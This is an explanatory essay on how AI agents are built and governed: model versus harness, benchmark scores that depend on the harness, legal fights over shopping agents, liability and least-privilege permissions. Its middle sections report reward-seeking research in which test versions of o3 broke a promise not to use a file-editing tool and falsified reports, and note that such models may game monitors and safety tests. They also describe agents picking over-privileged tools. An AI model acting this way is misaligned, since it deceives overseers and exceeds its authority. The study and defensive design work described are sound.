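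The harness also determines what stays in the model's context. Suppose the customer mentions at the start of a long chat that the shop has already refunded $15 of the $40. If the harness deletes the oldest messages when the context fills up, that remark disappears, and the model may well write a call to refund the full $40, even if its reasoning is sound given the text it has.

When a tool fails, the harness can report the error to the model, as Managed Agents does, or it can resend the request itself. If it resends the request, the model has no part in the decision to retry and receives only the final result.

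A developer can also have the harness end the loop early, for example after 20 steps. If the agent reaches that limit after finding the order but before paying the refund, the customer gets no refund, even if the model's next call would have been correct.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) has a longer list, which includes rate limits, the choice between several models, and what counts as success. Its main claim is that where these decisions are made, inside or outside the model, is a central choice in designing an agent.

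### The Cartesian cut

The paper calls the boundary between the trained model and the software around it the "Cartesian cut", after René Descartes, the philosopher who separated mind from body, but it makes no claim about whether models have minds. The cut differs from the usual line between brain and hands because the harness can handle part or all of memory and action selection, which most people would attribute to a brain.

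Animals have no such boundary. Even the bacterium *E. coli* senses chemicals and adjusts its movement to reach better surroundings. Nervous systems added layers of feedback, mostly without replacing the older ones. In people, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem maintain posture and breathing, the cerebellum uses predictions to correct movements, and the cortex adds longer-range predictions that influence the rest. On this account, brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction helped them do it. Language models developed in the opposite order. Training first makes a model good at predicting text, and engineers then attach tools and a harness that turn its predictions into actions.

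People don't make every decision in the brain either, since spinal reflexes correct errors before the cortex can respond. The paper doesn't conclude that agents should copy this arrangement. Much of the brain's structure reflects limits on energy and accidents of evolution, and it is unclear which parts matter for the abilities that agents still lack.

Developers have good reasons to separate an agent's model from its harness. Human-written text already contains working solutions, standard procedures and corrected mistakes, so a model trained on it doesn't have to rediscover them by trial and error. Developers can also log, test and restrict whatever passes between the model and the harness.

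The main drawback of the interface between the model and the harness is that everything has to cross it as text. The paper calls this the "symbol bottleneck". In a brain, signals about uncertainty and the state of the body are continuously available to the circuits that select actions. But if a harness allows at most 20 steps and doesn't write that limit into the context, the model has no access to it and may start a plan that needs 30. Information can also get lost in the other direction. If the model is unsure of an order number, the harness receives the same call as if the model were certain, unless the model mentions the doubt or the tool has an argument for expressing it.

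This makes agents sensitive to details of the harness. Rewording a prompt or reformatting a tool description can change an agent's behaviour even when the task is the same. A poor harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. A small fix to the harness may then unlock abilities that nobody had tested for, which the paper counts as a safety risk.

The paper sets out three design routes, which differ in where they put control:

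- **Bounded services** leave the power to act with people, and the model only advises, forecasts or checks. The costs are that bad advice can still do harm and that people may come to rely on it until their oversight is a formality.
- **Cartesian agents** combine a trained model with an engineered harness, as nearly all current agents do. Developers can build them quickly and inspect them easily, but they are sensitive to the harness, and errors accumulate over long tasks.
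- **Integrated agents** learn more of the control themselves, including what to remember, when to look for information and when to stop. Early examples are MuZero and Dreamer, which learned to predict the effects of their own actions in games, and robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Such agents may cope better with disturbances. But the training data is expensive to collect, and outside software has fewer points at which it can inspect or block a decision.

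The paper makes this argument about design without experiments of its own, and it leaves open which route will work best. The claim that results depend on the harness is easier to test, because one can run the same model in two harnesses.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games, but in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 percent, even though it had completed *Pokémon FireRed*.

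OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model received a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters.

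OpenAI ran the model on the public games in a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it (compaction). The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. Scores on this benchmark depend on how many moves the agent needs compared with people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

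OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that its official results leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But in September ARC Prize ran a similar comparison and announced that it would report both kinds of score from then on.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of the model on a set of unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Its best score was 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The adapter runs also cost less.

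The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7 percent even when the setting was "none". That is a little odd, since there should have been hardly any reasoning to preserve at that setting. Compaction may account for most of the gain there, but the published scores don't separate its effect from that of preserving reasoning.

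The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 100 percent with the adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness with OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
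| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* table lists scores by date, company and model, and gives GPT-6.2 a score of 100.00%. Someone reading only that table would naturally take the score as a fact about the model.

The two harnesses serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it. The Standard harness also leaves more of the record-keeping to the model, which has to select what to put in its notes. GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move, but still did worse than when software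 kept more of the record.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a navigation program, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says the results should count as the joint performance of the model and its tools, though here the model had written many of the tools itself.

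### Decisions that move into the model

Improvements in models can make parts of a harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, which some people call "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness so that the model could continue with a cleared context. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early, so the resets weren't needed.

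The engineers expect to keep rewriting the harness because of changes like this, though they give no figures for this case. Sonnet 4.5 had depended on a special feature of the harness to finish long tasks, and Opus 4.5 no longer did, although strictly speaking a bad habit had disappeared and no decision had moved between the harness and the model.

Reinforcement learning moves decisions into the model more directly. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cites ToolRL and ReTool, two projects that apply reinforcement learning to tool use, as part of a trend of moving control from the harness into the model. For example, a developer might once have written a rule that sends all arithmetic to a calculator, or one that stops after three failed searches. A model can instead learn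 from its scores on earlier attempts when to use the calculator and when to stop searching.

A model trained with reinforcement learning makes more of the decisions itself, but the boundary between it and the harness stays in place. The model still has to write its calls as text, and the harness can still refuse to run them. This is consistent with the paper's claim that the boundary doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

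Training can also fit a model to a particular harness. OpenAI trains its models with reasoning kept and compaction enabled, and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions unlike those it was trained in. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent is probably due partly to this mismatch, not to the harness alone.

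*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* suggests that companies may increasingly sell a model and its harness as one product. To users, the product would look like a single agent, but the boundary between model and harness would still exist inside it. The paper predicts that control will keep shifting into the model unless someone deliberately resists, which would improve performance but weaken outside oversight.

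### More than a reasoning engine

Sypherd and Belle found that many industry accounts describe the model as a reasoning engine. The phrase suggests that the model works out how to reach the operator's goals and adds none of its own, but training that rewards results can also affect what a model tends to pursue.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one such tendency, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on what it expects the grader to reward, even if users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect from behaviour because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the model acts just like one that follows their intentions. The researchers, most of them at Apollo Research or OpenAI, therefore changed what a model treated as true about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed.

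The researchers began with programming style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotes and users who prefer double quotes, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents covered only what each party wanted, not what AI models do, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents to teach the grader's preference because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt states the preference.

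Let R₁ be the share of programs with single quotes when the grader supposedly rewards them, and R₂ the share when the grader supposedly rewards double quotes. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, which would make a strong preference look weak.

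To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party, but it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. That is plausible, although a bias in the method would produce much the same result.

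They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. A constant bias towards the grader would not explain the rise, and if later versions were just better at absorbing documents, the other comparisons should have shifted more too. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed for two of the four main sets of tasks.

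In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, `edit_file`, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Δ (calculated from the two rates) |
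|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had any of the documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty. In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

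These figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the tested versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, with the same tool and instructions, one version's use of the tool depended much more than the other's on what it had learned about the grader. Describing the model as a reasoning engine leaves out this difference.

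### What outside limits can and can't do

One reply is that a model's tendencies matter little if its harness sets firm limits. The promise task partly supports this. The model could break its promise only because the harness still offered `edit_file` and ran the call. If the harness had refused every call to that tool, and no other tool could edit files, the model could not have made the forbidden edits, whatever it had learned about graders in training.

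The falsified reports are harder for a harness to prevent. If a company uses an agent to file reports, the harness has to allow the filing tool, and a false figure has the same format as a true one. Software could compare each report with the original records, but only if a developer had foreseen the problem and the records were available. The shop's $100 limit has the same weakness, since it would let a mistaken $90 refund through.

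*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly argues that limits at the boundary can restrict what an agent does but can't replace training a model to pursue the right things. A model trained hard to get results may learn to exploit gaps in the harness's checks, just as it may exploit gaps in the scoring.

Some checks are more vulnerable to reward-seeking than others. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader. If a harness uses a second model to judge whether each call looks acceptable, a reward-seeking model may write calls that look acceptable but aren't. A rule that always refuses `edit_file` doesn't depend on how acceptable a call looks.

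Developers can also try to train better tendencies into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task does things it isn't authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If both models ran under the same conditions, they behaved very differently without outside limits on either.

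But a perfect score is weaker evidence if the model is a reward-seeker. As Højmark and colleagues point out, such a model may do well on safety tests because it anticipates what the grader wants, and then behave differently where nobody is grading. Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it, though this is a reviewer's impression and not a measurement. An operator usually can't rerun a model's training to find out what it learned to pursue, but can remove `edit_file` from the list of tools.

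## Who decides what an agent may do

An operator can remove a tool from its own agent, but it can't make a bank approve a payment or a shop accept an order. Even a small online purchase can depend on seven parties, and they may disagree about whether the agent should take part at all. The analogy suggests instead that an agent's brain and hands have one owner, as a person's do.

### Seven parties to one purchase

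Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a $60 kettle. The agent's operator licenses the model from one company, gets the harness from another and rents a web browser that runs on a third company's servers. The shopper has given the agent a bank card and a login for the shop.

| Party | What it can grant | What it can refuse or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Use of the model | Can train the model to decline some tasks, update it or withdraw it |
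| Harness maker | Ways to connect tools and set rules | Can change the default rules in an update |
| Operator | Tools, instructions and approval rules | Can remove tools or stop serving the shopper |
| User (the shopper) | The task, and the use of a login and card | Can refuse an approval prompt or disconnect the agent |
| Tool provider (the browser company) | A browser for the agent to control | Can block certain sites or suspend the service |
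| Credential issuer (the shop for the login, the bank for the card) | Credentials, with whatever limits it supports | Can cancel a credential or decline a payment |
| Owner of the target (the shop) | Access to the store, and the sale itself | Can block the agent, cancel the order or close the account |

The model compares several kettles, picks one and writes the calls that take the browser to the checkout. The operator requires approval before any payment, so the harness shows the shopper a prompt, and the shopper agrees. The browser company's servers send the order. The shop accepts the login and the order, and the bank approves the charge because it is under the card's limit.

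Any one of these parties could have stopped the purchase, so none could have allowed it alone. The shopper can let the agent spend $60 but can't require the shop to deal with it. Some parties can also change the result without refusing anything. The same request may lead the agent to buy a different kettle the next day if the developer updates the model overnight or the shop changes how it ranks its search results.

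One company often has several of these roles. Here, the shop issues the login and owns the store. It still isn't obvious who owns the target, the customer account. The account holds the shopper's address and order history, but it is stored on the shop's computers and subject to the shop's terms. Most of the argument about shopping agents is about which of those facts matters more.

### Whose login the agent uses

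The easiest way for a person to delegate a task to an agent is to let it use their login. After someone logs in, the browser stores a small piece of data called a session cookie and sends it with every request so that the site recognises the account. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie. The site may suspect a machine from the speed of the clicks, but it cannot tell the agent from the person by the login alone.

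This makes the agent hard for the site to control. The agent can do everything the shopper can, including changing the delivery address and reading years of past orders. The site records the agent's actions as the shopper's, and it may have to lock the shopper out to cut the agent off. An attacker who misleads the agent can also use the shopper's full authority, a weakness that security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

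The alternative is to give the agent an identity of its own. Many services already do something like this for ordinary apps through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. The user logs in at the service and approves the app's request, and the service issues the app a token that covers only what the user approved. A calendar app might get a token for reading appointments but not for deleting them. The service can later cancel the token without changing the user's password.

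An OAuth token usually identifies an app and a user but omits much about an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining three tokens: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token that records what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. For the kettle, the delegation token could allow one order of household goods, up to $100, before Friday. The shop could check those limits itself, log the order under both names, and cancel the agent's access without cancelling the user's.

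In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper covers how to identify an agent, grant it authority, and trace its actions back to a person.

All of this would help when the parties want to cooperate. But a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, so the agent's maker may prefer that it go unrecognised. This was one of the issues between Amazon and Perplexity.

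### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can carry out tasks for the user, including shopping. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a site. Amazon could have used that line to block the Assistant.

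Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers.

The way Perplexity's Assistant works makes it less obvious who decides what it may do. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, such as where to go next on the site, and the shopper's own browser then exchanges data with Amazon. In the analogy, Perplexity runs the brain, and the hands are the browser, which belongs to the shopper.

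Amazon argued that the Assistant does far more than a traditional browser, which passively displays pages. Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also objected that Comet didn't disclose when an agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. The company's broader position, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, is that an agent inherits its user's permissions. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity on appeal in a brief by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), *Brief of Amici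 Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*.

The weakest part of Perplexity's case is its claim that the Assistant inherits the customer's permissions, since not every permission passes to a helper. Gym members usually can't lend their membership to a friend, but customers don't need a shop's consent to use a screen reader or a password manager on its site. The Assistant makes choices, as a friend would, but it runs inside the customer's own browser, which makes it more like those tools.

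In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect and threw it out on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main step in the court's reasoning, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the statute. A tool can't be the one who accesses a computer, so the court attributed the access to the user.

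Calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it was. Perplexity built it and sent it instructions throughout each task, but the court treated it as the user's tool because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

Earlier cases didn't fit well. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but that case was mainly about authorisation, and the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that only collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but the company's own servers didn't contact the site in either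 case.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges were concerned that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

The court stressed that its decision was narrow and didn't address other claims, such as those under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a site from its developer's servers. The kettle agent works roughly like this, because its rented browser contacts the shop from another company's servers rather than the shopper's own computer, though the shopper might not notice the difference.

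### From hacking law to contract law

The ruling did not give agents a right to use Amazon. In a footnote, the court wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn lost on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

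On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the order, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns how the Assistant connects to Amazon, since the August ruling depended on the facts then before the court.

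Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store got a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The comparison with delivery apps supports disclosure better than it supports a veto. A delivery app is a separate business between a restaurant and its customers, whereas Comet works inside the customer's existing account. Amazon also has its own assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch notes that critics fear rules against other companies' agents will protect it from competition. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to treat it as a neutral judge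 of which agents are safe.

Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because Amazon's objection is about the company that runs the agent, and keeping a password from the model doesn't necessarily keep it from that company. The same is true of the vaults in Managed Agents.

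Contract law is limited too, because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accepted its terms, so Amazon can close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. To use the same terms against an agent's maker, Amazon would have to show that the maker had also accepted them, or find another claim, such as that the maker had wrongfully led customers to break them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks what it means for Perplexity's users. The court wanted to protect them from criminal liability, but its decision that they were the ones accessing Amazon also made them the more natural people to sue.

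### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was mainly about the developer's control over its model, but in the Amazon case nobody argued much about the developer. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems.

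On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and, if it also hosts the model, can alter it or shut it off. A commander therefore can't be sure that the model will do a task its developer opposes.

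Anthropic has had more success in California, where a federal court found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In the court's view, the government punished Anthropic for openly stating what it didn't want its product used for.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws and the California finding was about why the government acted. A developer's influence could be a risk even if officials acted mainly out of annoyance at the developer's public position. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

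The majority's point about influence applies to civilian operators too. A shop that uses a hosted model for refunds depends on a developer that can change how the model handles them. This also helps the shop, because the developer can fix flaws without the shop doing anything. If the shop instead runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can no longer change it remotely. The model's training still affects how it behaves, and the shop is responsible for any repairs.

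### Who answers for harm

If the agent orders ten kettles when the shopper wanted one, the shop still receives a valid $600 order from the shopper's account.

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal is generally responsible for what the agent does within the authority given to the agent. If a human assistant had ordered the kettles, a court could ask what the shopper had told the assistant to do and what the shop had reason to believe. An AI agent can't be an agent in this sense, because it isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. That works well for a spreadsheet, but both the shopper and the operator could be described as using the kettle agent.

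Contract law gives the shop a fairly strong position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It also lets people cancel some mistakes they make in dealings with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. But that rule fits a shopper who types "10" by accident better than one whose own agent enters it by mistake. Unless the shop accepts a return, the shopper may well have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the operator.

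Responsibility for an agent's actions is easiest to assign when one company is plainly in charge of the whole system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The airline had put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares, so there was no other obvious party to blame.

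The kettle operator may blame others, arguing that the model misread the page, that the harness had a bug or that the shopper approved the order without reading it. Its contracts with the developer and the harness maker may determine which company bears the cost, but the shopper is not a party to them. The operator's terms with the shopper may also limit what it owes.

Product liability law can hold companies further up the supply chain liable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective AI system without proving carelessness. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but would not cover a purely financial loss such as the money spent on nine unwanted kettles.

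Courts may also look at how much a software company does for customers after they have its product. Goldman cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets in bulk. As Goldman reads the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several grounds. Goldman expects courts to examine what agent companies do for their users in the same way, with inconsistent results because nobody knows how much help is too much.

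Whichever law applies, the shopper needs evidence of where the error happened. The operator's log might show whether the model entered "10" or the number was already filled in on the page. If the agent used the shopper's own login, the shop's records would show only that the shopper bought ten kettles.

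## How limits on tools are enforced

The operator of the kettle agent could have tried to prevent the order for ten kettles by adding "Order one of each item unless told otherwise" to the model's instructions. This request would only have made the model less likely to write "10". The operator could also have limited the model's permissions by having the harness refuse any order for more than one of an item, which would have blocked the order even if the model wrote "10".

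A request such as "do not delete anything" takes seconds to write and can cover cases nobody thought to list. But if the agent has a delete tool and a working credential, the files are safe only as long as the model follows the request.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, measured how much requests help. They gave eight models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools go through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three have far more authority than the task needs, and one writes directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

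The researchers told the models to use the minimum necessary permissions and labelled each tool with its privilege level, but they didn't enforce any limits. At best, this raised the share of tasks that a model completed without a high-privilege tool from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, and newer models may well do better. But in the other half of the tasks, the model either used more authority than it needed or didn't finish. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the labels alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

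### Least privilege

The standard principle for deciding which permissions to grant is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible. At an airline, for example, booking staff need to make and cancel reservations, but only gate staff need to print the full passenger list.

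Few organisations get close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis which found that cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another which found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for granting permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions for each task.

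### Calculating an agent's reach

Several limits together determine how close an agent is to least privilege. An action–target pair is an operation together with the thing it affects, such as deleting rows in the sales database. An agent's reach is the set of pairs it could actually carry out. A pair is within reach if there is at least one call that:

- the harness's check allows,
- the sandbox and network let through to the target, and
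- the target accepts, given the credentials the agent can obtain, including any key in a file its code can read.

If every call takes the same route, the reach R is the overlap of three sets:

R = H ∩ S ∩ C

where H is the set of pairs the harness allows, S the set the sandbox and network allow, and C the set the credentials allow. If there are several routes, each needs its own limits. The shop's $100 rule covered `issue_refund` but not `run_code`, so it did little to reduce that agent's reach.

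Suppose an agent prepares a weekly sales report. It has to list the tables in the sales database, read some rows and save a summary, so it needs 3 pairs of an operation and a database. The company has given it a general credential that allows 40 operations on all 5 of its databases, so its reach is 40 × 5 = 200 pairs. A network rule that blocks 3 of the other 4 databases cuts the reach to 40 × 2 = 80 pairs, which is still 77 more than the agent needs.

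A narrower credential would do much more:

| What the credential allows | Reach without the network rule | Reach with the network rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 operations on 5 databases | 200 | 80 |
| 40 operations on the sales database | 40 | 40 |
| 3 operations on 5 databases | 15 | 6 |
| 3 operations on the sales database | 3 | 3 |

If the agent holds the narrowest credential, the network rule doesn't change what it can reach. The rule is still worth keeping, because someone might later give the credential more permissions or leave another one where the agent can read it.

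Counting pairs is crude, since it treats reading a table the same as deleting it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, weight unneeded calls by the harm they could do. A reversible read counts as 1, a reversible action that affects someone else as 3, an irreversible action on the user's own things as 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money as 27. Their measure of leakage is

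leakage = (total weight of the unneeded calls a system allows) / (total weight of all the unneeded calls tested)

An unneeded payment therefore counts as much as 27 unneeded reads.

### Allow lists, deny lists and finer rules

An allow list permits only the actions it names, while a deny list permits everything except the actions it names. Suppose the sales agent keeps its general credential and the network rule, so its reach is 80 pairs. If the harness denies the 10 operations that delete data, 30 × 2 = 60 pairs remain. If it allows only the 3 operations the report needs, 3 × 2 = 6 remain. If a software update then adds 5 new operations that the credential also covers, the agent's reach grows by 10 pairs under the deny list but stays at 6 under the allow list.

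Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allow lists because a mistake in one usually blocks something legitimate, so someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a deny list may go unnoticed for a long time. The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate everything the agent will need, and many people avoid this work by writing very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands, and many of these rules would let it run almost any program.

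Rules can also restrict a tool call's arguments. In one task that Sharma and colleagues used, a landlord's notice says the rent is going up by 100, and the agent has to change the user's standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. A rule that allows the payment-changing tool by name would also let the agent redirect a different payment to a stranger. Over 97 tasks, a list of the right tool names had a leakage of 0.355. A list that also fixed the arguments reduced this to 0.002, but blocked about 9 percent of the calls the tasks required. The researchers wrote the second list from the benchmark's answers, which no real operator would have.

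Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write such rules for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting there. Ordinary software compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed replacement, the software applies the change automatically when

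A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

New rules can take effect without approval only if they allow nothing the old ones refused. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. So if a malicious email leads the model to propose forwarding the whole inbox, the software will at least pause for approval.

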